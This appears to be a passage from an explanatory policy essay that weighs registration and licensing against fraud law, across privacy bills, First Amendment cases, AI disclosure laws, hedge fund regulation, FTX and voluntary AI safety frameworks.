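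CCIA complains that differences between state laws raise costs for companies that operate nationally. Some differences are real. *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* reports that from January, Delaware's law will cover companies that handle the data of 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, and will require them to vet the outside companies that receive that data. But Mondaq's *The Privacy Patchwork Grows* says the four newest laws follow the same general framework as earlier ones, so companies can probably adapt their existing compliance programmes.

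In 2000 Swindle listed CCIA among the associations that favoured self-regulation. CCIA now wants a single national framework. In April 2026 House Republicans introduced a bill to create one, the SECURE Data Act, and a subcommittee held a hearing on it on 3 June. The bill would give people the right to access, correct and delete their data and to refuse targeted advertising, and it would require companies to secure personal data. These provisions are close to what the FTC's majority requested in 2000.

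The SECURE Data Act would also override most state privacy laws and bar private lawsuits. Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act* explains that a company would have at least 45 days to correct a violation, and could escape liability by correcting it and promising in writing not to repeat it. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* notes that this right to correct violations does not expire.

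The bill would limit companies to data they reasonably need for their disclosed purposes. Null criticizes this limit because the FTC Act already requires companies to follow their published policies, so a company that wants more data could simply disclose more purposes.

The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The last two bipartisan privacy bills in the House, from 2022 and 2024, would have let individuals sue.

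## Publishers and fundraisers: where courts preferred fraud law to registration

Congress could have passed a general privacy law in 2000 but chose not to. A government that wants to license publishers or fundraisers may not have that choice, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Under it, courts can strike down a rule that burdens speech if a milder one would achieve the same purpose, and judges usually point to a ban on fraud as the milder rule.

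### Limits on fundraising costs

The village of Schaumburg, Illinois, let charities ask for money on the street or door to door only if they spent at least 75 per cent of their receipts on "charitable purposes". Salaries, overheads and fundraising costs didn't count towards the 75 per cent. Citizens for a Better Environment couldn't meet this requirement, and the village refused it a permit. In *Schaumburg v. Citizens for Better Environment* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule by eight votes to one.

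The Court accepted that the village had good reason to prevent fraud, but thought the 75 per cent rule did little to prevent it. Suppose two charities each collect $100,000. One spends $60,000 on staff who go door to door explaining how a local factory pollutes the river. The other promises donors it will buy wheelchairs, then spends $80,000 on a different cause. The rule bans the honest charity and allows the dishonest one. It also restricts speech, because people usually explain their cause when they ask for donations. The Court said the village could punish false statements directly and require charities to disclose their finances.

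Maryland had a similar limit but granted waivers to charities that couldn't raise money within it. The Court struck that down too, in 1984. North Carolina then tried regulating the professional fundraisers whom charities hire, using three rules:

- **Fees.** The state presumed that a fee of more than 35 per cent of the money raised was unreasonable, though the fundraiser could try to prove otherwise.
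- **Disclosure.** Before asking for money, fundraisers had to tell people what share of their collections over the past year had reached charities.
- **Licences.** Professionals had to wait for the state to approve a licence, while volunteers could start as soon as they applied.

The Court rejected all three rules in *Riley v. National Federation of Blind* (1988). It held that the fee rule would expose honest fundraisers to a lawsuit over every expensive campaign, which would be hardest on small or unpopular charities. In rejecting the disclosure rule, it protected speakers from compelled statements of fact as fully as from compelled statements of opinion. It also expected many donors to hang up before a fundraiser could explain the percentage the rule required them to disclose. The licensing rule set no deadline for a decision, so an official could silence a fundraiser by not acting on an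 application. The Court left open whether a licence with a short deadline would be constitutional.

*Riley* still allowed a good deal of regulation. Nobody had challenged North Carolina's other disclosure duties, and the Court approved of making fundraisers say that they were professionals. A donor could then ask how much would reach the charity, and state law required an honest answer. The state could also make fundraisers file financial reports and publish the reports itself.

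### Suing a dishonest fundraiser

In 1991 the Illinois attorney general tried the remedy that the Court preferred, suing two companies for fraud. The companies raised money by telephone for VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans, and kept 85 cents of every dollar that Illinois donors gave. According to donors' sworn statements, callers told one person that at least 90 per cent went to the veterans, and told another that there were no labour costs because all the members were volunteers. The Illinois courts dismissed the fraud claims because they thought *Riley* required them to.

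In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed Illinois's fraud claims to go ahead. It held that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, but it relied on the strict proof that Illinois law required. The state had to prove the usual elements of fraud, including a knowingly false statement, by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

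Failing to mention the 85 per cent fee was not enough to establish fraud. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, added that the companies would not have been liable for fraud if they had said only that donations would be used for charitable purposes. A careful fundraiser can therefore keep most of the money by staying vague, just as the second Northlight could sell its battery by not mentioning temperature.

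Many charities feared even this limited use of fraud law. Public Citizen, a consumer group, filed a brief for itself and 175 other non-profit organisations. It was concerned that officials could decide after a campaign, without warning, that the campaign had cost too much. Under a registration rule, an honest fundraiser at least knows beforehand what the state expects. The Court answered that the state had to prove deliberate lies, whereas North Carolina had made fundraisers defend their fees.

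Fraud law did little for VietNow's donors. Between July 1987 and the end of 1995, the companies collected about $7.1 million and kept slightly more than $6 million. They continued collecting for about four years after the state sued. When the Supreme Court ruled, twelve years into the case, no court had yet decided whether the callers had lied.

Registration had not protected the donors either. Illinois already required fundraisers to file their contracts with the attorney general, where anyone could read about the 85 per cent fee. Almost every state had similar filing rules, and the companies did not object to them. But a person answering the telephone was unlikely to look up a contract before donating. Customers of financial advisers with misconduct records were similarly unlikely to check those records.

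Much larger charity frauds have also gone on for years under this combination of filing rules and fraud law. In 2015 the FTC and all fifty states sued four cancer charities, alleging that they had taken more than $187 million from donors between 2008 and 2012 and spent most of it on fundraisers and on the charities' operators, their families and their friends. These cases can't show how common charity fraud is, or whether a 75 per cent rule would have reduced it.

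In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report the names of their largest donors to the state. California said it needed the names to detect fraud, but it had rarely used them to start an investigation, and it could have demanded them from a particular charity when it suspected wrongdoing.

### A convicted adviser's newsletter

Almost any licensing system would have strong grounds to ban Christopher Lowe. He ran a registered investment advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration. By then courts had convicted him of misusing a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud and stealing from a bank. He went on selling newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the main one had as many as 19,000 subscribers. The SEC asked a court to stop him because he was unregistered. It did not claim that anything in the newsletters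 was false, and there was no evidence that he traded in the shares he wrote about.

All eight justices who took part in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) sided with Lowe, but for different reasons. Five avoided the constitutional question by holding that the law on investment advisers exempted genuine publications with a general and regular circulation, and that Lowe's newsletters qualified despite his record. The newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice, whereas Congress had meant to regulate people who advise individual clients.

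Justice White and two other justices thought that the law did cover Lowe, and that using it to stop him publishing was unconstitutional. White reasoned that a person who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement for that client is practising a profession, for which the state can require a licence, while a person who offers the same opinions to anyone who will buy them is publishing. He called the ban "too blunt an instrument", since it suppressed honest advice in case some future advice was dishonest. The SEC could use the law's anti-fraud provisions instead.

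White also noticed a problem with the majority's approach. Suppose Lowe buys a cheap share, recommends it to his readers, and sells when their orders push up the price, a practice called scalping. If everything he writes about the company is true, his only deception is his silence about his own shares. Silence is usually fraud only if there is a duty to speak. The law on investment advisers imposed such a duty, but the majority had decided that Lowe was not an investment adviser. The majority replied that mail fraud and other securities law would catch many scalpers, which White thought uncertain. Lowe also no longer had to file the reports that helped the SEC discover scalping. White would have kept the reports and the anti-fraud rules, and given up only the power to stop Lowe from publishing.

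### Software that gives advice

The constitutional question came up again over futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them, required publishers of trading advice to register. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, they had to keep lists of their subscribers and open their financial records to audits. Those who didn't register risked fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison. Large newspapers such as *The Wall Street Journal* were exempt, so the burden fell on small competitors.

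Frank Taucher, who published a trading almanac, sued with other publishers and some of their readers. One of the publishers, Robert Miner, also sold software that analysed prices and suggested when to buy or sell. Users chose the prices and settings, but the software did not collect information about their savings or tolerance for risk, and two people who entered the same numbers got the same answer.

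Judge Ricardo Urbina (1999), in *Taucher v. Born*, ruled for the publishers after a three-day trial. Applying White's distinction, he found that they sold ideas to the public and never advised individual customers or traded for them. Requiring them to register was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official allows it, which courts almost never accept. The CFTC could refuse to register someone for "moral turpitude" or a perceived lack of honesty, even if they had never published anything false. The Institute for Justice (2000), which represented the publishers, reported that the CFTC changed its rule the following year because of the case.

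AVCO lost a similar argument in New York. It also sold trading software, but it gave customers a telephone number for further advice and arranged for brokers to make the trades. It told customers to obey the software's buy and sell signals automatically, and made false claims about profits. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court considered this marketing and held that signals sold for people to follow without thinking were not protected speech. A publisher's freedom from registration may therefore depend on whether its customers are supposed to make up their own minds.

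### Where the reasoning stops

These decisions don't show that fraud law prevents as much harm as registration. White quoted a 1939 ruling that punishing fraud might well be "less efficient and convenient" than giving officials power over who may speak, but that this did not justify restricting speech. Under Becker's and Shavell's theories, by contrast, the more efficient approach is the right one. Urbina quoted an earlier justice's view that in matters of speech "every person must be his own watchman for truth". That argument is about how far to trust governments, and it would hold even if many readers lost money.

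The reasoning also covers a narrow range of businesses, and it doesn't protect people who hold customers' money or give them personal advice. Lowe did not contest an order to stop running a telephone hotline for subscribers who wanted individual advice. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that a state can still regulate harmful commercial activity when speech is part of it, as the law professor John Matheson notes in a 2009 article on blue-sky laws. The Court's decision in *Hall v. Geiger-Jones Co.*, which approved licensing for securities dealers, still stands.

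Suppose Northlight published a magazine about home batteries. A state could not require a licence to publish it, but could ban the sale of untested batteries, because a battery is not speech. A rule requiring Northlight to print a warning would fall in between, since the state would be telling the company what to say.

### Challenges to AI disclosure laws

Companies have begun using the First Amendment against laws that make AI developers publish information. Courts judge such laws by one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe:

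| Test | What the state must show | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Social media companies' reports on how they handle topics such as hate speech | Blocked in 2024 |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Summaries of AI training data | In force while the case continues |
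| Lenient review of commercial disclosures | The facts are uncontroversial, relevant to a substantial interest and not too burdensome to disclose | Warnings about radiation from mobile phones | Upheld in 2019 |

The training-data case concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compelled it to speak.

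On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the decision. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model's training included medical data. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence the output of xAI's models, but Bernal found nothing in the law to support this.

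Bernal then chose the intermediate test, under which a court decides whether the state has gone further than it needs to, a milder version of the question in *Schaumburg* and *Riley*. He did not answer that question, but wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had presented more evidence. He did not hold that fraud law would be an adequate substitute for AB 2013, though xAI could still try to prove that some narrower measure would be adequate.

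xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and the Knight Institute, which supports the law, listed the case as still in briefing in August. In April xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports.

The Ninth Circuit has been less friendly to disclosure laws than Bernal was. In 2024 it blocked another California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed that part of the ruling as a victory against censorship. The judges applied strict scrutiny and suggested relying on existing criminal laws as one less restrictive option. Defenders of new industries make a similar argument, although this case was about children's exposure to harmful content rather than AI.

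AB 2013 mostly requires companies to disclose facts, and Sokhansanj and Arnold think such laws are easier to defend than laws that make companies give opinions on disputed questions. This distinction matters for SB 53, the California law that requires leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies publish policies they already had, which would help California defend that requirement. But a developer's estimate of how dangerous its model might be is a judgement rather than a fact, so the disclosures most relevant to safety may be the hardest to defend in court.

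## Derivatives, hedge funds and crypto exchanges: registration tested against fraud law alone

Firms that manage other people's money can rarely use the First Amendment to avoid registration, so lawmakers have been able to choose between requiring it and relying on fraud law. Within eight years, the SEC required hedge funds to register, a court struck down the requirement, and Congress imposed it again. Economists could therefore compare similar funds, and sometimes the same ones, under mandatory registration and under fraud law alone.

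### Brooksley Born's questions about derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or whether a borrower repays a loan. In the 1990s the CFTC regulated futures traded on exchanges, but not most "over-the-counter" derivatives, which banks and large companies negotiated privately.

Brooksley Born took charge of the CFTC in 1996. Marketplace (2009) put the face value of over-the-counter derivatives in those years at roughly $20 trillion, growing by about 20 per cent a year. Face value is far more than the parties could lose. Born worried more about the market's secrecy than its size, because nobody had to keep records and the CFTC couldn't tell how much fraud there was.

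Early in the job, Born had lunch with Greenspan. She told Stanford Magazine that he predicted they would never agree about fraud, because he saw no need for a law against it. According to her account quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, he reasoned that the customer of a dishonest floor broker (someone who carries out customers' orders on an exchange) would notice and take his business elsewhere.

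These reports all rest on Born's memory, but the view fits what Greenspan had written in 1963. It goes further than the usual argument against special rules, which relies on fraud law to deal with cheats. But customers had already failed to drive cheats out of the trade he mentioned. In 1989, after undercover FBI agents had worked in the Chicago futures pits, prosecutors charged nearly fifty traders, many of them with cheating customers.

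In May 1998 the CFTC published a paper asking whether over-the-counter derivatives needed rules on matters such as record-keeping and disclosure, but it did not propose any. According to Frontline's *Brooksley Born*, Greenspan and the Treasury's two most senior officials, Robert Rubin and Larry Summers, still persuaded Congress to stop Born, who chaired the CFTC. Greenspan testified that July that private deals between professionals needed no regulation beyond the existing supervision of banks and securities dealers, because professionals had shown they could protect themselves against fraud and default.

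Two months later Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with a huge derivatives portfolio, nearly failed, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by a group of banks. Congress still froze the CFTC's work on new rules, and Born left in 1999. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 then exempted most derivatives between large, sophisticated parties. The SEC could still punish fraud in those based on securities, but Congress forbade it to require records or reports to prevent it. The Cato Institute had recommended something similar for stock markets.

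### A crisis without many lies

The best-known casualty of this arrangement was the insurer AIG. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to pay if a borrower defaults. A bank that owned $100 million of bonds backed by home loans, for example, could pay AIG a small yearly fee to cover its losses if the bonds failed. AIG made such promises on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-related securities and set aside very little to meet them. When the securities lost value, the contracts required AIG to hand over cash it didn't have, and in 2008 the US government began a rescue that eventually grew to about $180 billion.

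Prosecutors investigated whether AIG's executives had lied about these risks and brought no charges. If the executives believed the swaps were safe, AIG resembles the Northlight that never tested its battery in the cold, and fraud law could not have prevented the disaster. Compulsory records might have shown officials how much AIG had promised. But AIG already had a federal supervisor, which failed to understand the danger, so records alone might not have been enough.

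Fraud was common elsewhere in the crisis. For example, lenders and borrowers widely overstated incomes on mortgage applications. That was already a crime, so it is evidence of weak enforcement rather than of a gap that a derivatives regulator would have filled.

In October 2008 Greenspan told a House committee that he had found "a flaw" in his understanding of how markets work. When asked whether he had been wrong about derivatives, he answered "partially". He accepted that credit default swaps had serious problems but said other derivatives were working well. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made the main derivatives dealers register and report their trades.

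### The hedge fund rule goes on and off

A hedge fund is a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. Its managers can borrow heavily and bet on prices falling, which most funds for the general public can't easily do. The argument for relying on fraud law should be strongest here, because the customers are rich and can hire experts to check the manager.

The company that manages a fund registers with the SEC, rather than the fund itself. A 1940 law exempted managers with fewer than 15 clients, and managers counted each fund as one client, so someone who ran ten funds with ninety investors each had only ten clients. Honigsberg (2019) explains in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* that unregistered funds were still subject to anti-fraud rules, and that officials with reason to suspect fraud could investigate them.

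After LTCM's near-failure and years of debate, the SEC voted 3–2 in 2004 to count investors instead of funds. Most unregistered managers would have to register by February 2006. Registration added several duties:

- **Disclosure.** The manager filed a public form listing conflicts of interest and past offences, among other things. Lying on it was perjury.
- **Records.** The manager kept emails and the calculations behind reported profits.
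- **Compliance.** The manager adopted written procedures and appointed someone to enforce them.
- **Custody.** A bank or broker held the clients' assets.
- **Inspection.** SEC examiners could visit without suspecting fraud. Between 2004 and 2015 they examined 11 to 18 per cent of all registered advisers each year.

The registration rule did not restrict what a fund could invest in. *Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2013) cites the SEC's estimate that registering would cost a manager $45,000 at first and $25,000 a year afterwards. It also quotes Greenspan, who doubted the SEC would detect irregularities and expected any it did find to be "of mainly historic interest".

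According to congressional auditors, the SEC examined 321 hedge fund managers in the year after the rule. It found deficiencies at 294 of them and fraud at 23, or about 7 per cent. Examiners may have visited the managers they suspected most first, so fraud was probably less common among the rest.

Phillip Goldstein, who ran the fund company Bulldog Investors, sued the SEC over the rule. In *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), a federal appeals court unexpectedly struck it down. The court reasoned that a manager advises the fund and owes its duties to the fund, so the SEC could not declare every investor a client. Managers who had just registered could withdraw until the end of January 2007, but more than half stayed registered.

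The decision also revealed a gap in fraud law. One of the main bans on fraud by investment managers protected "clients", and the court had just ruled that investors in a fund were not clients. The SEC had to write a new anti-fraud rule in 2007 to make sure those investors were covered.

Dodd-Frank abolished the old exemption, and most hedge fund managers had to register by the end of March 2012. Managers with less than $150 million in US assets had to file only parts of the public form and did not face routine inspections or the compliance rules.

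### What the forms revealed

A disclosure rule is wasteful if investors already know what it makes managers disclose. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues tested this in *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, using the forms on file in February 2006, the month of the deadline. They matched the forms to a commercial database, which gave them a sample of 2,299 funds run by 879 companies. They called a fund a "problem" fund if its managers reported past legal or regulatory trouble, from a civil lawsuit to a felony.

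About 16 per cent of the hedge funds were problem funds, and managers of all kinds reported trouble at nearly the same rate. But problem funds had many more conflicts of interest: 73 per cent had a sister company that was a broker, compared with 24 per cent of other funds. Problem funds also earned less, about 0.77 per cent a month compared with 0.91 per cent for other funds.

Lenders seemed to know which funds were risky. On average, problem funds borrowed less than other funds, even though the forms had only just become public. But when funds did well, investors put new money into risky ones as readily as into safe ones.

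The study can't show whether investors lacked the information or didn't care about it. It has only one set of forms, so it estimated each fund's risk in earlier years from features such as age, size and fees, which matched the forms only loosely. Lower borrowing might also reflect the managers' own caution. Disclosure also helps only if somebody reads it. The hedge fund Amaranth, which collapsed in September 2006, apparently never filed the form although it had to, and its investors stayed.

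The forms were useful to anyone who did read them. Honigsberg cites research on investment managers generally, which found that investors would have avoided more than 40 per cent of the money lost to fraud if they had avoided the 5 per cent of managers whose forms suggested the most risk.

### Too few small losses

To find out whether registration changes behaviour, economists need a sign of dishonesty that doesn't depend on officials catching anyone. Otherwise more inspections would look like more fraud. Hedge funds' reported valuations provide such a sign because the funds often own assets with no market price and have to value these themselves.

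Suppose a fund loses 0.1 per cent in a month, and its manager raises the value of an obscure bond to report a gain of 0.1 per cent instead. One such month would not be suspicious, but if a fund reports many tiny gains and hardly any tiny losses over several years, its manager has probably been adjusting the figures. Madoff reported only 16 losing months out of 215. Unusually high profits every December are another warning sign, because managers' bonuses usually depend on the fund's value at the end of the year.

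Dimmock and Gerken (2016), in *Regulatory Oversight and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds*, compared managers whom the 2004 rule forced to register with managers who had registered earlier. Other changes, such as in market conditions, should have affected both groups. The detailed figures here come from their 2013 working paper, which covered 1,022 managers, of whom 627 had registered earlier and 395 registered because of the rule. After the court decision, 119 of the 395 withdrew their registration.

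Before the 2004 rule, 53 per cent of the funds that would have to register showed at least one of five suspicious patterns. Afterwards this rate fell by about 7 percentage points relative to funds that had already registered. The funds that later withdrew had started out worse, and they improved by at least 15 points. After they withdrew, their misreporting again rose above that of the earlier registrants, then fell as Dodd-Frank approached. Foreign funds that the 2004 rule did not cover showed no change when it took effect.

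This on-and-off pattern is hard to explain unless the rules caused it. The main weakness of this evidence is that managers chose whether to withdraw, and those who left may have had the most to gain from looser rules. Their behaviour may therefore overstate the effect of deregistering an average fund. It is still relevant to whether registration should be voluntary, since the managers who most needed oversight may have been the ones who withdrew.

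The change between periods is more informative than the 53 per cent figure itself, which does not estimate how many funds cheated because honest funds can also fail the tests. If each of five separate tests wrongly flagged one honest fund in ten, about 41 per cent of honest funds would fail at least one.

Investors did respond to registration itself. Funds that deregistered lost about 5.5 per cent of their money each quarter as investors pulled out. This was the kind of market discipline Greenspan expected. But it followed a rule that had made registration normal, since investors had not punished unregistered funds before 2004. It also did not stop the funds that deregistered from misreporting.

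### Does disclosure do the work?

Honigsberg studied the same events and the later Dodd-Frank rules, using only two warning signs: high December profits and a shortage of small losses. The table gives the average number of signs per fund in the 30 months before and the 30 months after each change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **2004 rule** | | |
| Newly registered funds (126) | 0.26 | 0.17 |
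| Already registered funds (235) | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| **Dodd-Frank rules adopted in 2011** | | |
| Newly registered funds (112) | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Funds that only had to file the form (112) | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Already registered funds (569) | 0.32 | 0.36 |

In 2004 the average number of signs per fund fell by 0.09 among the newly registered funds and rose by 0.16 among the others, so the estimated benefit is 0.25 fewer signs per fund. After adjusting for differences between the funds, the estimates range from 0.21 to 0.35 across the two changes.

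Most of the 2004 benefit therefore comes from the comparison group getting worse. Honigsberg found that foreign funds with no connection to US regulation followed the same trend, which suggests that market conditions were responsible. The 2011 result is more convincing because the newly registered funds themselves improved a great deal. The evidence from the court decision is weaker than in Dimmock and Gerken's study. Funds that withdrew seemed to do worse, but the difference disappeared when Honigsberg compared them with very similar funds.

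Small funds improved as much as the rest, although they only had to file the form. One reason may be that the form asks whether an independent accountant audits the fund, and a manager might be embarrassed to answer no. After Dodd-Frank, 24 of the 65 newly registered funds without an auditor hired one, though 11 of these had to because they held clients' assets. Of the 46 that already had an auditor, 8 switched, all to one of the four biggest firms. None of the 247 audited funds in the comparison group switched. Misreporting fell most at funds that hired an auditor.

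This suggests how registration and fraud law can work together. Under fraud law alone, a manager with no auditor could avoid the subject. The registration form required an answer, and because a false answer was perjury, the easiest way to give a respectable one was to hire an auditor.

Inspections may still have an effect. Honigsberg's closest comparison, between funds just above and just below the $150 million line, included only 49 funds and was too imprecise to rule out a large difference. Dimmock and Gerken found larger improvements at funds nearer to an SEC office, which suggests that the prospect of a visit mattered.

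Honigsberg's main analysis also included only funds that reported for all 60 months, though a broader sample gave similar results. Misreporting is not always fraud, since some managers may simply have been optimistic about assets that nobody could price.

None of these studies compares the benefits of registration with its costs. By the SEC's estimate, the 395 managers in Dimmock and Gerken's sample would have paid about $18 million to register and $10 million a year afterwards. Dimmock and Gerken cite an estimate that one kind of misreporting had shifted $1 billion to $2 billion between investors. The registration costs are much smaller, but the SEC may have underestimated them, and much of the $1 billion to $2 billion was one investor's gain at another's expense.

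### The same law with a different enforcer

Dodd-Frank also made it possible to test the effect of enforcement separately from that of legal duties. Congress moved investment advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators, to free the SEC's staff to oversee hedge funds. Many of these advisers serve ordinary savers. Their legal duties to clients stayed the same, and only their regulator changed.

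Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that left SEC oversight with 4,683 that stayed under it and managed less than $1 billion. They counted client complaints against almost 90,000 individual advisers from 2009 to 2014.

In an average year about 11 in every 1,000 advisers received a complaint. The move to state oversight added 3 or 4 per 1,000 relative to firms that stayed, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. This is partly because complaints, which were falling everywhere after the financial crisis, fell less at the firms that moved.

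The pattern of complaints suggests that advisers behaved worse, rather than that state officials were better at encouraging clients to come forward. Complaints rose most where state regulators had the fewest resources, at firms far from the regulator's office, and among advisers with previous complaints. Firms with less sophisticated clients accounted for most of the increase, so it probably didn't come from clients watching their advisers more closely.

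The main weakness is that the SEC's workload changed too, so the comparison may partly reflect better or worse supervision of the advisers it kept. Charoenwong and colleagues accept that their estimate of the effect's size is only suggestive. They also had to treat complaints as a sign of bad service, although some complaints are unfounded.

This is evidence that even a good law is not enough by itself, whether it is a fraud law or a registration law. It fits Becker's point that deterrence depends on the chance of punishment as well as the penalty. Advocates of the change had expected state officials to have more time and a stronger interest in protecting local people. The results suggest that registration can lose much of its benefit when the regulator is underfunded, even if the rules stay the same.

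### FTX in America and Japan

A crypto exchange lets customers trade coins such as bitcoin, and usually holds their money and coins as well. As of 2022, no federal law clearly required exchanges dealing only in such coins to register as exchanges, although the SEC argued that many tokens were securities and that its rules applied to those. Most American exchanges had state money-transfer licences, which were not designed for this business.

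Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges. Its terms of service told customers that their coins remained their property. But FTX secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, take customers' money and spend it on investments, loans and political donations. In November 2022 a journalist's report on Alameda's finances led customers to demand their money back. FTX was about $8 billion short and filed for bankruptcy within days.

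Fraud law then worked about as well as it could. Police arrested Bankman-Fried within five weeks of the bankruptcy, a jury convicted him within a year, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. But the customers' money was gone before prosecutors acted, and the exchange's accounts stayed frozen.

FTX's Japanese customers did much better. Japan had required exchanges to register since 2017, three years after the disaster at the exchange Mt. Gox, and it tightened its rules after another at Coincheck in 2018. By 2020 an exchange had to put customers' cash in a trust and keep their coins separate from its own, with at least 95 per cent of the coins offline. When FTX began to fail, Japan's financial regulator also ordered the Japanese subsidiary to keep its assets in the country. The subsidiary's customers could withdraw their money and coins again from 21 February 2023, just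 over three months after the collapse.

| | American customers | Japanese customers |
|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | Fraud law and state licences | Registration and separate customer assets |
| Access returned | Payments began in 2025 | February 2023 |
| What they received | Cash, based on prices in November 2022 | Their own cash and coins |

FTX's American customers eventually recovered more than most people had expected. In 2025 the bankruptcy estate paid customers with claims of up to $50,000 about 120 per cent of what it owed them. Customers with larger claims on the US exchange had received 95 per cent by the end of September 2025. Much of this was luck, because some of FTX's investments had risen sharply in value, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic that the estate sold for about $1.3 billion.

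These percentages also overstate how well customers did, because the court valued each claim on the day of the bankruptcy, when crypto prices were very low. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim for about $16,900, so even a 120 per cent payout was only about $20,000. A Japanese customer got back the bitcoin itself, which traded above $70,000 throughout 2025.

FTX owned LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that had registered with the CFTC and had to keep its customers' property separate. LedgerX stayed solvent, and its customers' money was safe. FTX's main international business had also registered, in the Bahamas, but its customers lost access to everything. Registration alone therefore did not protect customers. A rule that kept assets out of the owner's reach, backed by an authority that enforced it, seems to have protected LedgerX's customers.

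One group of companies isn't enough evidence to settle whether registration protects customers better than fraud law alone, since the Japanese business was much smaller and its managers may have been more honest. Japan's rules also limited customers' choice, because an industry body had to screen new coins before exchanges could offer them. And people who call for regulation don't always want to protect customers. In 2022 Bankman-Fried lobbied Congress for a law that would have put crypto exchanges under the CFTC, and critics in the industry accused him of trying to handicap his competitors.

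### American crypto law since FTX

Congress has regulated one part of the crypto market: stablecoins, digital tokens that are supposed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires issuers to get official approval, hold a dollar of cash or other safe assets for every dollar of tokens, and publish the contents of this reserve each month. The Act takes full effect by January 2027.

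It does not regulate exchanges like FTX. In July 2025 the House voted 294 to 134 for a bill that would, the CLARITY Act. Exchanges that trade "digital commodities", a category meant to include bitcoin, would have to register with the CFTC and keep customers' assets separate from their own. The SEC would oversee many sales of new tokens. In January 2026 the Senate's agriculture committee, which oversees the CFTC, approved its own version on a party-line vote.

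Supporters of the CLARITY Act say that exchanges need clear rules and that customers need the protection FTX's customers lacked. Opponents fear that companies would use the bill to escape the SEC's stricter rules, leaving some investors less protected than they are now. Like the federal privacy bill, the CLARITY Act will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

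## Voluntary AI safety frameworks and the industry's plan to police itself

No US federal law requires a company to register or get a licence before it releases an AI model, so the main AI-specific safeguards are those that companies have promised to follow. Most of these promises concern frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Since January 2026, California has required leading developers to publish a safety framework, but each company still decides what to promise in it.

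### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A safety framework has three main parts. Suppose Northlight published one for its home batteries. It would name a danger threshold, such as a battery catching fire in freezing weather. It would describe a test, such as charging fifty batteries in a cold chamber. And it would promise a safeguard if any of the fifty caught fire, such as adding a heater before selling more batteries.

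Anthropic published the first well-known AI safety framework in 2023. A model would cross one of the framework's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 the company tested its new model, Claude Opus 4, and couldn't rule out that it had crossed this threshold. Anthropic therefore released it with extra safeguards, including filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft.

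In this case, Anthropic's framework led it to take precautions that no law required, even though the test result was unclear. But Anthropic had chosen the threshold, run the test and judged the result itself, and could rewrite the framework at any time.

### The promises since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House. CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven* lists their promises, which included internal and external testing for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks, sharing information about risks, and keeping unreleased models secure. The White House was drafting an executive order on AI at the time, so the companies had reason to think rules might follow.

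Nine more companies joined later. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen whether they would keep their promises. *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only a few publicly said yes and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies that didn't publicly say yes may have continued their safety work, but their promises to Biden didn't reliably indicate what they would do under Trump.

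At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could set its own. According to TVC News, governments and companies agreed that a summit in Paris in 2025 would define common thresholds, but the Paris summit did not do so.

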